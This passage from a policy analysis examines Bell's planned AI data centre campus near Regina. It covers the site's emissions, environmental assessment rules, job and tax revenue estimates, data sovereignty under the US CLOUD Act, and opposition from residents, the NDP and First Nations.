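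The expansion's power plant would also produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A 900 MW plant might emit a few hundred tonnes a year with catalytic controls, or a couple of thousand without them. Bell's rezoning application puts the plant "at a location further from Regina" (Smith, 2026, *Site plan for Bell AI data centre expansion near Regina revealed*). Fewer people would probably breathe its exhaust there, but those who live nearby don't yet know they would be its neighbors. The first phase's generators will emit the same pollutants at the campus whenever they run.

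Smith reported that Bell had applied to rezone 895 acres from agricultural to light industrial use for the expansion, more than five times the area of the original site. The land lies east and south of that site and reaches the Highway 1 Bypass. Bell would build up to nine more single-story data center buildings there from 2027 to 2030 or later, and all traffic would go through the existing campus. Bell says that much of the land will stay in crops and that the families selling it can lease it back to farm. The sales also need approval from the Farm Land Security Board, which oversees who can own Saskatchewan farmland.

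### Heating campuses with waste heat

Bell, the University of Regina and Saskatchewan Polytechnic are studying whether heat from the data center could warm the two schools' buildings. Bell also has an agreement with George Gordon First Nation on a heat-reuse project. The First Nation's main reserve is about 100 kilometers north of Regina, too far to pipe warm water, so that project would presumably have to be near the data center.

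The first phase will give off close to 300 MW of heat, far more than two campuses could use. But the fluid leaving a data hall is usually only warm, and older buildings tend to need hotter water, so the campuses might have to install heat pumps as well as several kilometers of insulated pipe. Demand for heat would also disappear in summer, when the data center is hardest to cool.

The climate benefit would be small. If the campuses replaced 500,000 gigajoules of gas a year, they would avoid about 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 2 percent of the first phase's emissions. The schools might still save money on heating, particularly if Bell gave them the heat for free.

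### Which environmental assessments apply

Bell began building the first phase without a full provincial environmental impact assessment. In such an assessment, a developer studies a project's likely effects, the public comments on the findings, and the environment minister decides whether to approve the project.

In April, the opposition New Democrats asked why the project had not had an environmental assessment. *Saskatchewan NDP still seeking answers on Bell data centre* (Bamhour, 2026) reports that Environment Minister Darlene Rowden replied more than 200 days later, saying the ministry knew Bell had designed the project to reduce its environmental effects. Her reply doesn't explain why the ministry considered those measures sufficient. Harrison had said in September that the original project had gone through an environmental assessment, but he may have meant a less formal review or Bell's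 own studies.

Saskatchewan's Environmental Assessment Act doesn't automatically require an assessment for projects above a certain size. It applies to projects with certain effects, such as heavy use of a provincial resource, pollution that no other law regulates, or changes to the environment that cause widespread public concern. Developers can ask the ministry for a ruling or judge for themselves whether the Act applies. A 300 MW data center could plausibly fall under the Act or outside it, although public concern is easier to see now than it was in January.

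Bell says a provincial assessment "is required before operations," but it is unclear whether this includes the first phase. If it does, Bell has only months left to complete a process that often takes more than a year. The statement more likely refers to the expansion, because Bell's rezoning application uses nearly the same words for it. Even for the expansion, Bell should need approval before it starts to build, not just before operations, because the act bars a developer from going ahead with a project it covers until the minister approves.

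The gas plant will probably face a federal review too. Under the Impact Assessment Act, new fossil-fuel power plants of 200 MW or more must go to the Impact Assessment Agency, which decides whether a full assessment is necessary. The federal government can also accept a provincial assessment instead. The first phase's 300 MW of on-site generators also exceed the threshold, but it is unclear whether backup equipment counts as a power plant.

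Because the halls and the plant would be on separate sites, Bell and its partner could submit them for separate assessments. Reviewers looking only at the halls would find almost no water use and few direct emissions, while those assessing the plant might take its 900 MW of demand as given and not consider whether wind power or more efficient cooling could reduce it.

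## What would Saskatchewan gain in jobs and public revenue?

Most of the public revenue would come from sales tax on the tenants' computers and from selling electricity to the first phase. The project would create few permanent jobs for its cost. Bell forecasts up to 600 at full size, or one for about every $83 million invested.

### The job forecasts

Bell and the province forecast jobs for the first phase in March and for the whole campus in September.

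| | March: first phase, 300 MW | September: full campus, 1.2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | At least 800 | 800 to 1,200 |
| Permanent | At least 80 | Up to 600, including about 100 in management |
| Off site | Up to 750 | Up to 3,000 |

The forecast for construction jobs barely rises, although the project is four times as large. Bell would build the expansion in stages, so it would mainly employ a similar number of workers for longer. Bibic's count of workers in November was already near the top of the September range. Employing a thousand people for five years would still provide 5,000 person-years of work, a substantial gain for the building trades.

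John Watson, who runs Bell's business and AI division, told Cairns (2026), in *Bell touts Saskatchewan AI expansion as jobs, investment grow*, that the project's steel was made and fabricated in Saskatchewan. Behlen, which supplies the pre-engineered building parts, is in Brandon, Manitoba, so some of the work goes outside the province. *What Bell’s $50B-plus AI project could mean for northern Sask* (Goldsworthy, 2026) says northern Saskatchewan should not expect construction jobs in its own communities.

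The permanent jobs include technicians, operators and managers. Chris Beaudry, the energy and resources minister, told Goldsworthy to expect 280 to 500 operations jobs, plus 100 managers at the Bell AI Fabric head office. The province's upper figure of 500 includes staff at the gas plant.

These numbers are plausible. Longo and Hurlbert cite a study of American data centers that found 0.15 to 0.35 operations workers per megawatt. At that rate, the first phase would employ 45 to 105 people, a range that includes Bell's 80, and the full campus would employ 180 to 420. Even with the power plant's staff included, 500 would be near the high end.

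The off-site jobs are much harder to check. Bell attributed its figure of 750 to "industry research" and its figure of 3,000 to "precedents in other markets", without naming the research or the markets. Both work out to exactly 2.5 jobs per megawatt, so Bell probably multiplied the March figure by four. Longo and Hurlbert objected in June that nobody had defined or substantiated the 750 jobs.

The province also made the forecasts sound firmer than Bell did. Bell Canada wrote in March that the project could create "as many as" 750 community jobs. The Government of Saskatchewan added all 750 to the construction and permanent jobs and called the total of 1,630 a minimum. In September, Bell called the 3,000 jobs "offsite and community" work, while the province said they would be in security, logistics and maintenance, paNOW reported. A data center does need such workers, but 3,000 would be at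 least five times its permanent staff.

### Investment per job

The $50 billion plan would create 600 permanent jobs, at a cost of $83 million per job. The first phase would cost more per job, at nearly $150 million. Meta's project in Alberta would cost about $59 million per job, based on $17.6 billion for the data center and power plant and the estimate of about 300 permanent staff in the Government of Alberta's *Who benefits from data centre development?*.

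Most of this money would buy computers made elsewhere, which need few people to run them. Longo and Hurlbert note that other kinds of development create far more jobs per dollar. This difference matters more when a government subsidizes the companies than when they spend their own money.

Jobs per megawatt is a better measure of the first phase, because that phase will use power that SaskPower could sell to someone else. At full load, it would use as much electricity as about 4,000 Saskatchewan households for each of its 80 permanent jobs. This matters much less for the expansion, which would supply its own power.

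### What happened after other data centers opened

Economists usually divide a project's jobs into three groups, as *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains. Direct jobs are in building and running the site, indirect jobs are at its suppliers, and induced jobs come from workers spending their wages. Forecasters estimate the indirect and induced jobs by multiplying the direct jobs or spending by regional ratios.

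That method counts gross jobs. If an electrician leaves a potash mine to work for Bell, it counts a new job, but the province gains one only if the mine hires a replacement who would otherwise have been out of work. Saskatchewan is also building the Jansen mine and refurbishing coal plants, so many of Bell's construction workers might have had other jobs without the data center.

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, by Bahar and Wright, estimates the net gain in jobs by comparing American labor markets that received a large data center with others where a developer announced one and then canceled it. Data centers tend to go where employment is already growing, so places with canceled projects make a fairer comparison than the average county. The paper reports roughly 100 to 200 additional jobs in a typical county, no change in wages, and a 2 to 5 percent rise in home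 prices.

Bell's site resembles colocation, in which a landlord leases space to tenants who may have few local staff. Researchers found that data-processing jobs grew around colocation sites. Telecommunications jobs grew around data centers that large technology companies run for themselves, but not around colocation sites. The Bell AI Fabric head office could make Regina an exception.

Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, found even smaller job gains in Texas. Each data center opening added about 195 jobs in non-residential building construction but produced no detectable net gain in the information sector, which includes data centers. New data-processing jobs seemed to replace other jobs in the same sector.

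Yue and Zeng of Georgia Tech estimated a larger effect, with county employment rising by about 3.5 percent after a data center opens, according to Straight Arrow News' *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. In the Regina area, which has roughly 140,000 workers, that would be almost 5,000 jobs, more than Bell forecasts for permanent and off-site work combined. But they compared places before and after a data center arrived, and companies often choose places that were about to grow anyway.

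Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to avoid that problem by predicting each county's data center growth from its distance to long-haul fiber lines and its college-educated population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad. They too found that employment rose. Gains in construction jobs were strongest in the early years, while gains in data-processing jobs lasted longest. House and electricity prices also rose.

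All of this research is American, most of the data centers in it were much smaller than Bell's, and the results are still changing. An earlier version of Bahar and Wright's study found that wages rose by 3 to 4 percent, but the effect disappeared when they expanded their sample. Still, the careful estimates give little support for 3,000 off-site jobs. If each of the 600 permanent jobs supported one or two others, a common range for regional economies, there would be 600 to 1,200 off-site jobs.

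### The $12 billion of "economic value"

In March, Bell forecast up to $12 billion in economic value for Saskatchewan, most of it the price of computers that the data center's tenants would import. Bibic told BNN Bloomberg that the figure combined the cost of those computers with Bell's own spending, Policy Options reported. The province would collect sales tax on the computers and gain some installation work.

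Reporters therefore had good reason to treat the $12 billion as investment. The province encouraged this reading by putting "$12 Billion Project" in the headline of its announcement and "economic value" in the text. 620 CKRM reported a project "estimated at $12 billion", and Taylor, writing for The World-Spectator, called the project the third-largest investment in Canadian history.

Companies normally estimate economic value with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If a builder charges $100 and spends $40 on local concrete, total output is $140, because the $40 counts twice. Gross domestic product (GDP) includes it only once, so GDP rises by no more than $100. A forecast of "economic value" could mean total output or GDP, and the figure can be larger still if it adds up many years.

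Bell's *Building Canada's AI economy* describes how the company calculated its national totals at 800 MW. Bell used Statistics Canada's multipliers and a Goldman Sachs benchmark for the tenants' investment, and counted replacement hardware over the life of the contracts. Bell does not say whether it calculated the Regina figure the same way.

The figures for individual sites suggest that it did not. Bell claims $1.8 billion of economic value for a 14 MW data center near Winnipeg, or about $129 million per megawatt. Regina's $12 billion works out to $40 million per megawatt. Counting several generations of computers in Winnipeg and only one in Regina could explain the gap. Neither figure is a good measure of how much richer a province would become.

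### What the public would collect

Neither Bell nor the province has published a full estimate of public revenue. The table gives rough estimates for the first phase, assuming the usual taxes apply.

| Source | Estimated amount | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax on construction and the first computers | $700 million, once | Province |
| Sales tax on replacement computers | $600 million every five or six years | Province |
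| Electricity sales, before costs | $235 million a year | SaskPower |
| Corporate income tax from Bell | Up to $30 million a year | Province |
| Property tax | Perhaps $12 million a year | Sherwood and the province |

Sales tax would be the largest gain. Bell estimates $3 billion for the whole campus at the full rate, so it appears to expect no exemption. Many American states exempt data centers from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost it an estimated US$1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Brookings.

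Tax revenue from replacement machines is less certain, because it depends on the tenants staying, buying new machines at a similar price, and not persuading a future government to exempt them. Even if the tenants left after a few years, the province would keep the tax on the first set of machines.

Most of the electricity revenue would go toward SaskPower's costs. The expansion would increase that revenue only if Bell bought backup power from SaskPower or paid to use its lines.

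The corporate tax estimate starts with the $400 million of annual EBITDA that BCE expects from the first phase. Deducting about $170 million for interest and wear on the buildings leaves $230 million, which would yield about $28 million a year at Saskatchewan's general rate of 12 percent. Bell could pay much less in the early years by writing off its equipment faster. Canada also divides a company's taxable profit among provinces according to its sales and payroll in each. If Bell kept the data center inside its national business, the small staff in Regina could reduce Saskatchewan's share. CoreWeave, which is losing money, may owe little income tax for years.

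Meta's project is the nearest comparison for property tax. The mayor of Sturgeon County expects at least $40 million a year from it, the Government of Alberta reports. At the same rate per megawatt, Bell's first phase would generate $12 million a year. This is only a rough guide, because Meta's total includes a large power plant and Saskatchewan has its own assessment rules and tax rates. Alberta municipalities can tax the land, buildings and power plant but not the computers, according to Alberta Municipalities' *Property taxes generated from a data centre*. If Saskatchewan does the same, most of the $12 billion will be exempt from property tax.

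Even a few million dollars a year would be a large sum for Sherwood, which has about a thousand residents. Regina, where many of the workers will presumably live, may get none of it. The city and Sherwood jointly plan the area that includes the site, and a developer there would normally file a concept plan that covers how tax revenue is shared. City planners waived that step for Bell, according to *Regina Mayor Excited for New AI Data Centre Near City* (2026).

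Alberta expects about $250 million a year in public benefits from Meta's project, including royalties on the gas it burns. Saskatchewan would collect few royalties on the gas for Bell's plant, since most of its gas comes from Alberta. Alberta has no provincial sales tax, but it charges large data centers a levy of up to 2 percent of the value of their computers. The centers can deduct this levy from their provincial income tax. If Alberta collects the levy every year, it could raise about as much over the life of a machine as Saskatchewan's one-time 6 percent sales tax.

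### Did the province ask for enough?

Beveridge argued in Policy Options that Saskatchewan had put three Crown corporations, SaskPower, SaskTel and SaskEnergy, to work for Bell without securing an adequate return. The province has not published the full terms of the partnership or any performance guarantee.

Beveridge wants companies to pay more for scarce power and make binding commitments on jobs and local purchasing, with penalties for missing them. He also wants the province to define data sovereignty in law, require Indigenous ownership, publish the terms of large deals and let a legislative committee review them before anyone signs. His model is BHP's Jansen mine, where he says the province obtained binding employment and procurement terms because BHP needed its electricity.

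The comparison with BHP is only partly fair. BHP also pays royalties, but those are payments for the minerals it extracts, and Bell extracts none. Bell could also have built in Alberta, while BHP had to mine where the potash is. But Bibic has said that Bell chose Saskatchewan mainly because power was available there, which gave the province a good deal of leverage.

Harrison hopes Bell's payments will hold down power rates. He also told reporters in March that SaskPower could supply new uranium, potash and copper mines as well as Bell, 620 CKRM reported. If it can, the province gives up little by selling power to Bell, but if it can't, Beveridge is right that each megawatt should sell for more than the usual rate.

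Bell responds that it is risking its own money. In September, Beaudry told Goldsworthy that Bell was fully funding the expansion and the province was contributing nothing. That answers a complaint about subsidies, but Beveridge's main complaint is about what the province received for its power and the work of its Crown corporations.

Bell has offered other benefits, though few are firm. It would reserve up to 10 MW of wholesale capacity in the expansion for SaskTel. That is less than 1 percent of the campus, and SaskTel would presumably have to pay for it. Bell is also discussing research and training with the University of Regina and Saskatchewan Polytechnic. Longo and Hurlbert point out that having a data center nearby does not give researchers access to its computers, and they want those commitments in writing.

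Beveridge is most persuasive on disclosure, because nobody outside the deal can work out the province's net gain without knowing the power rate and the cost of the Crown corporations' work. He gives too little weight to ordinary taxes, which Bell and its tenants owe without any special agreement. The Data Centre Framework, published after his article, addresses part of his concern about power but not his call for binding job commitments. In the final agreements, the province could ask Bell to guarantee 280 permanent jobs at full size, the low end of Beaudry's range. That should cost Bell little if its forecast is sound.

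## Would it give Canada control of its own AI computing?

The plan would give Canada only partial control. In the first phase, Canadian companies will control the building, the electricity and the network connection, but two American companies will own and run the computers. American authorities can demand data from those companies even when the data is stored in Regina. Bell has promised to reserve some of the computing for Canadian users but has not said how much. The expansion has no tenants yet, so who would run its computers is undecided.

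### The case for building at home

Moe told the September summit that data centers increasingly hold Canadians' personal, financial and commercial information. He said Canada could build its own or leave its "data sovereignty in the hands of other countries", The Canadian Press reported. He promised in BCE's release that the data would be "stored by a Canadian company and protected under Canadian rules". Bibic said the campus would give governments, businesses and researchers a "secure, sovereign foundation" for AI. Carney said it would "keep control of the most important things in our lives", according to paNOW.

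Two days later at All In, an AI conference in Montreal, federal AI minister Evan Solomon argued more broadly that if Canada doesn't build and innovate at home, it will have to buy or rent from others and live by their rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Build data centres here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says* (2026). He added that "sovereignty's not isolation" and that Canada should work with countries that share its values. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, summarized the federal position as faster AI development on the condition that Canada keeps more control of its infrastructure, computing capacity and data. Sovereignty was already a sensitive subject in Canada. In August, President Donald Trump had renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America", and the new name had appeared on some online maps in Canada.

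Solomon's argument is strong where Canada has too little computing of its own. A university that can't find enough at home has to send its work abroad, where foreign law applies and a foreign company decides who gets served first. But Solomon was talking about national policy, and the choice between building and renting is less clear in Regina, where a Canadian hospital that buys computing from CoreWeave will be renting from an American company in a Canadian building.

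### Who holds each layer

Data residency means keeping data on computers in Canada. Data sovereignty means that the data and the computing are also under Canadian law and control. Beveridge's test in Policy Options is whether the operator "answers only to Canadian law". Bell's site clearly offers residency, but whether it offers sovereignty depends on who controls each part of it.

| Layer | Who holds it in the first phase | Home country |
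|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Bell | Canada |
| Electricity | SaskPower, plus Bell's own gas generators | Canada |
| Network | Bell and SaskTel | Canada |
| Computers | Cerebras and CoreWeave own them | United States |
| Chip design | Cerebras and Nvidia | United States |
| Daily operation | Cerebras and CoreWeave | United States |
| Customers | Mostly the tenants' own, not named | Unknown |

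Bell may not always own the building. Canadian law requires the largest phone and internet carriers to be Canadian-owned, but that rule doesn't cover their data centers. In 2020, Bell sold 25 data centers to Equinix, an American company, for $1.04 billion, according to The Logic. The federal government can review foreign takeovers on national security grounds, so it could try to stop a similar sale in Regina.

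The network is a more certain benefit. Internet traffic between two Canadian cities sometimes passes through the United States, and a direct link to Bell's national fiber network can avoid that.

No Canadian company makes chips that could replace the ones going into the Regina data center. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures both Cerebras' processors and Nvidia's GPUs. Nearly every country depends on foreign chips in the same way. If relations with Washington got worse, installed chips would keep working, but there would be trouble later when the machines needed parts, software updates or replacement. The United States already restricts which countries can buy advanced AI chips, though it hasn't aimed those rules at Canada.

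Day-to-day control depends mostly on who operates the computers. The operator's administrators can usually access customers' data, decide whose work runs first and cut off an account. Cerebras' programmers in Toronto add to Canadian expertise, but they still answer to a company in California.

Canada would keep some physical control over the site. Canadian police could seize a machine with a warrant, and SaskPower could cut off the site's electricity. But shutting the site down would be much easier than running it for Canadians without its American operators.

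### What the CLOUD Act allows

The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), a 2018 American law, lets American law enforcement demand data from a technology company wherever the company keeps it. The law grew out of a dispute that began in 2013, when prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. Microsoft argued that American warrants didn't cover data stored abroad, and an appeals court agreed. Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case.

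The act covers companies that are under the jurisdiction of American courts and offer communication services, data storage or computer processing to the public. It requires them to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control". Cerebras and CoreWeave are American companies that rent out computing, so the act almost certainly applies to them.

The act doesn't let American agencies browse the machines in Regina. To get the contents of files, prosecutors generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the files hold evidence of a crime. They can get other records, such as a customer's name and log-in times, with a subpoena or a lesser court order. A company can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand that would make it break Canadian law, though the judge may refuse. The act also doesn't require a company to decrypt files when only the customer has the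 key.

Whether American authorities can obtain data under the act depends on who controls it, so the act could affect two customers in the same hall very differently. As a landlord, Bell would normally have no access to its tenants' files, so an order served on Bell would produce little. A petition to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada therefore overstates the act's reach in claiming that it will give American authorities jurisdiction over data at the facility.

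Bell's own data may not be completely out of reach of American courts either, because they can claim jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. BCE has a New York stock listing and owns Ziply Fiber, and a prosecutor could argue that this is enough to cover files Bell holds in Canada. Bell would have a much better chance of resisting such a demand than CoreWeave, especially if it keeps its Canadian systems separate from Ziply's.

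American government demands for foreign business data seem to be rare. Amazon has said that since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the government any business or government customer's content from servers outside the United States. Still, no American company can rule out having to hand over such data. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft France executive, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval.

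The act also lets the United States sign agreements under which each country's authorities can send orders directly to the other's companies. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, and Canada began negotiating one in 2022. The British agreement bars American authorities from targeting people in Britain, and Canada would presumably want the same protection. Even with that protection, a Canadian agreement would let American authorities send some orders directly to companies such as Bell.

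### One hospital, two operators

Suppose a hospital in Saskatoon sends patients' scans to Regina, where AI checks them for tumors. American investigators suspect one patient of insurance fraud in the United States and want that patient's scan.

If the hospital rents its computing from CoreWeave, the investigators can ask an American judge for a warrant and serve it on CoreWeave in New Jersey. CoreWeave then has to hand over any requested data it controls, including a copy stored in Regina. The court can forbid CoreWeave from telling the hospital. CoreWeave could object that Saskatchewan's health privacy law prohibits the disclosure, but an American judge would decide how much weight to give that objection, and no Canadian judge would need to see the request.

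If the hospital uses a Canadian operator with no American business, investigators have no practical way to enforce the warrant. They would have to ask the Canadian government for help under a treaty between the two countries. Canada's justice department would review the request, and a Canadian judge would decide whether to order the operator to hand over the scan. The investigators might still get it, probably months later.

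The hospital could reduce its risk with CoreWeave by having the scans deleted as soon as the model has processed them, which would leave CoreWeave little to hand over. It could also encrypt its stored files and keep the key. But a computer normally has to decrypt a scan to analyze it, so encryption protects stored scans better than scans being analyzed. Some newer chips can shield data from the operator even during processing.

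Bell's plan to offer Cerebras computing to its own customers falls somewhere between these two cases. The Government of Saskatchewan said in March that AI work would run on Bell's and its tenants' platforms, with storage in "Bell's sovereign AI cloud". The hospital would have most of the protection of a Canadian operator if Bell ran the machines and Cerebras engineers couldn't log in, but little more than it would with CoreWeave if Cerebras ran them. Which arrangement Bell intends is unclear, so a hospital would need to ask before signing.

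### How much would Canadians get?

Bell said in March that it would dedicate "a significant portion" of the first phase's power to sovereign computing for Canadian government agencies, researchers and businesses, according to Pipeline. Bell didn't give a percentage. Even a tenth of that power would be 30 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's recent GPUs, so a modest share could help Canadian researchers substantially.

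The promise is hard to reconcile with the leases. Wealth Professional reported that Cerebras and CoreWeave had leased all 300 MW for their own customers, and that Bell had reserved a significant amount of computing for its clients. These statements can both be true if Bell's clients will use machines that a tenant owns. Pipeline reported that Cerebras will give Bell AI Fabric customers access to its technology, which supports this explanation. In that case, the reserved computing would depend on an American company's hardware and probably its staff.

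Bell also promises less than the word "sovereign" suggests. It guarantees that the data will stay in Canada and that the service will meet "strict chain-of-custody and residency requirements". A chain of custody is a record of who has handled the data, which would help a hospital find out about a disclosure afterward but wouldn't prevent one. Bell markets its sovereign data centers to businesses in similar terms, citing their Canadian location, private cages and layers of physical security.

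No law or public contract guarantees the reserved share, and the first phase is exempt from the province's Data Centre Framework. Beveridge pointed out that no public document specifies how large the share is, how anyone will track the data, or what "sovereign" legally requires of Bell and its tenants. The private leases may contain such terms, but a Canadian researcher couldn't normally enforce a contract between Bell and Cerebras.

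Bell may also be tempted to let the reservation shrink, because customers who want Canadian control are slow to commit. Computers held for them earn nothing while idle, and the tenants could rent the same machines to someone else.

Bell has repeated its commitment to Canadian control for the expansion, but the only capacity it has said it will reserve is 10 MW or less for SaskTel. The expansion's first tenants could again be American, because it is unclear, according to Blakes, whether the framework's ownership principle covers tenants.

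### Defining sovereignty in law

Beveridge wants Saskatchewan to replace these general promises with a legal standard. It would set a minimum share of capacity for Canadian users and require a record of data flows that an auditor could check from entry to exit. These protections would have to continue when a tenant left. The standard would also require a "sovereign tier" of computing, run by an operator outside American corporate jurisdiction.

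Bell could probably meet the first three requirements by writing them into its leases. Neither current tenant could run the sovereign tier. Bell might also have trouble running it because of its American business, unless it set up a separate Canadian operator or the law allowed limited American ties.

Two of Bell's other projects come closer to what Beveridge has in mind. Under a memorandum with Queen's University (2025), in Kingston, Ontario, Bell would finance and build a supercomputing center, while the university would choose the chips and run the computer. Bell also has an agreement with the operator BUZZ HPC, the manufacturer Hypertec and Cohere. Bell says Hypertec builds the hardware in Canada around Nvidia's technology. The chips would still be American in the second project, and very likely in the first, but no American landlord or cloud company would run them.

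A law that only required data to stay in Canada would do much less. In 2004, British Columbia began requiring its public bodies to keep personal information in the country, largely out of concern about American surveillance powers. It dropped the general requirement in 2021, partly because the rule kept those bodies from using common online services. A Saskatchewan law should therefore focus on who operates the computers, and could apply the strictest rules only to sensitive work such as handling health records.

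The province would have a hard time imposing new terms on the first phase, because Bell has already signed the leases. It could more easily impose them on the expansion, by making the standard a condition of the final agreements. That might mean fewer tenants, because CoreWeave and similar companies want to sell to customers everywhere, and a large reserved share would leave them less capacity to sell. A minimum of 5 or 10 percent would be easier for them to accept, and would still come to 60 or 120 MW at the full 1.2 GW.

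### Federal policy and Bell's site

The federal government is paying for a public supercomputer and, separately, encouraging companies to build large commercial data centers. Canada's national AI strategy, *AI for All*, supports both as part of "sovereign Canadian AI", according to Lawson Lundell.

Applications for the supercomputer opened on April 15, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). Mondaq reported that up to $890 million is available over seven years to design, build and run it, and that companies can take part only as partners in a group. The 2025 federal budget proposed $925.6 million over five years for sovereign AI computing, according to Cartt.ca. The two amounts probably overlap.

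The commercial program offers much less. From January 15 to February 15, 2026, the government took proposals for data centers of more than 100 MW. BetaKit's *Feds call for proposals to build large-scale data centres in Canada* says the aims included AI sovereignty, Indigenous participation and the use of Canadian suppliers. Successful applicants could get a non-binding memorandum to explore federal support. *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026), from the law firm Torys, notes that the government had given few details on how a memorandum would lead to support.

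Telus's project in British Columbia is part of this program. It would have three facilities, according to Fraser Valley Today's *Telus and feds announce AI data cluster in B.C* (2026). When Solomon announced the project in May, the Government of Canada said it had not yet committed or distributed any funding under the program. Telus runs its own computers in Rimouski and says that site has sold out. If Telus also runs its own computers in British Columbia, a Canadian company would have the operating role there that Cerebras and CoreWeave have in Regina.

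Bell's Regina site does not appear to have a federal memorandum or federal money. At 300 MW, the first phase was large enough for the program, but Bibic said in March that it had no public funding. Carney called the project sovereign as a political endorsement, which gave it no legal status. Bell's signature on the federal principles for responsible data centers doesn't establish Canadian control either, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed them too. The principles have no binding definitions or penalties, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework*.

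Federal policy also doesn't require complete independence. In February, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to expand secure computing and reduce "strategic technology dependencies", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). By that looser standard, the first phase is a modest gain because it adds computing in Canada under a Canadian landlord. But it does little to reduce dependence on the United States.

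The federal government could get firmer control by becoming a customer. If it leased 100 MW of the expansion, it could choose a Canadian operator, reserve computing time for researchers and require audits. The lease would also give Bell one of the tenants it needs. At the first phase's rates, the rent would be about $170 million a year and the computers would cost about $3.3 billion, more than three times what the 2025 budget proposed for sovereign AI computing.

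## Who objects, and what could they change?

Opponents are unlikely to stop the first phase, which has its municipal approvals and is well into construction. They have a better chance of delaying or changing the expansion, because Bell still needs several government decisions and a First Nation could challenge those in court. Residents, the opposition New Democrats and two First Nations want more consultation, and some want construction to pause until it happens.

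### Residents and Sherwood's council

Sherwood's council had the most direct power over the first phase. It could have refused to rezone the land in February or rejected the development agreement in April, but it approved both unanimously. Residents' formal chance to object was the public hearing before the February vote, five weeks before Bell and the province announced the project.

A development agreement is a contract between a municipality and a developer. In Saskatchewan it usually covers roads, drainage, utility connections and fees. It is unclear whether Sherwood's agreement also limits noise or requires Bell to publish its monitoring results, which would both matter a lot to the neighbors.

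Opposition became much more visible after Bell announced the expansion. *Protesters disrupt RM of Sherwood meeting over Bell AI data centre expansion* (Olecko, 2026) reports that on September 23, protesters marched around the municipal office with noisemakers, then entered the council meeting and chanted until the councillors left. One protester, the retired family doctor Sally Mahood, said she had no objection to AI in medicine but saw this project as profit seeking. Another, Taran Ulrich, said the process had not been democratic.

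The council held a hearing on the expansion on November 5 and voted the same day. Blake reported that residents and First Nations representatives raised concerns about consultation and the environment while protesters gathered outside. The council unanimously rezoned the 895 acres and amended the municipality's official community plan. Councillor Kevin Chekay did not take part because he owns some of the land Bell intends to buy.

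The municipal election was four days away, and the four council members the province had appointed in April were about to leave. Erika Ritchie, the New Democrats' critic for government relations, objected that a largely appointed council was clearing the way for the expansion (Cairns, 2026, *NDP questions timing of rezoning vote for Bell AI data centre*). Without Chekay, appointees held at least three of the six remaining votes. They had full legal authority, and the council could not have functioned without them. But Bell had no tenant for the expansion and did not plan to start building before 2027, so waiting for an elected council would probably have done Bell little harm.

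The new council could try to reverse the rezoning, but that would take another bylaw and hearing, and changes to a municipality's official plan normally need provincial approval. The council would have more practical influence over the expansion's development agreement, assuming Bell needs one as it did for the first phase. It could ask for a decibel limit at the property line, for example, or public reporting of groundwater results.

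Other councils on the Prairies have been less willing. In Alberta, Red Deer County's council rejected the rezoning a data center needed, according to CTV News' *Central Alberta data centre proposal defeated* (2026). Rocky View County, which borders Calgary, paused new proposals in July until it could write rules for them, according to The Canadian Press' *Councillors in rural county bordering Calgary vote to pause data centres* (2026).

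Regina's city council has much less power, because the site is outside the city limits. On October 14, after nearly seven and a half hours of debate, it voted 5–4 to seek more information about the campus's effects (Conroy, 2026, *Regina council backs closer scrutiny of Bell AI data centre expansion*). City planners had already waived the concept plan that would have given Regina a chance to negotiate over tax revenue. The vote may get residents some answers, but it doesn't give the city a say over Bell's permits.

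### The call for a moratorium

On September 15, the day after the summit announcement, New Democratic leader Carla Beck called for a moratorium on building hyperscale (very large) data centers. She wanted it to last until the province had a process for assessing such projects and had consulted the public, according to The Canadian Press' *Saskatchewan NDP calls for moratorium on construction of data centres* (2026). Beck also announced an online petition for a pause, Chiong reported in *AI data centre expansion faces growing opposition* (2026).

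The party collected 3,967 signatures in the three days to the morning of September 18, equal to about 0.3 percent of the province's population. Sally Housser, its energy critic, said few of its petitions had done as well. She complained that mid-sized condominium projects had faced more scrutiny (Cairns, 2026, *Housser blasts government for lack of consultation on AI data centres*).

Pausing only the expansion would cost little until Bell found a tenant for it. But Chiong's description of the petition suggests that the pause would cover the first phase. That pause would cost far more, because the first phase is fully leased and well under way.

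Housser, an opponent, said Moe and Harrison had given "a blanket no" to further consultation. That account is consistent with the Data Centre Framework, which leaves public consultation to municipalities.

The New Democrats can't impose a moratorium from opposition. The governing Saskatchewan Party won 34 of the 61 seats in 2024, and the next election isn't due until October 2028. By then, all four halls of the first phase should have been running for most of a year, but much of the expansion would still be unbuilt, so a tenant considering a lease in 2027 has to allow for a change of government partway through construction. The New Democrats could have more influence over such tenants if they said which conditions would satisfy them.

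The party has also asked the government to reveal where developers want to build the other 30 or more data centers, Olecko reported. The province could do that without delaying any project.

### Carry the Kettle asks for a pause

Carry the Kettle First Nation, a Nakoda community whose main reserve is about 90 kilometers east of the site, says it sent Moe and Bell a registered letter on May 13 asking for information and received no reply. On October 5 it published a letter calling for an immediate pause. *Two First Nations demand engagement on Bell AI Data Centre project* (Cairns, 2026) reported that letter the next day, along with one from Standing Buffalo Dakota First Nation.

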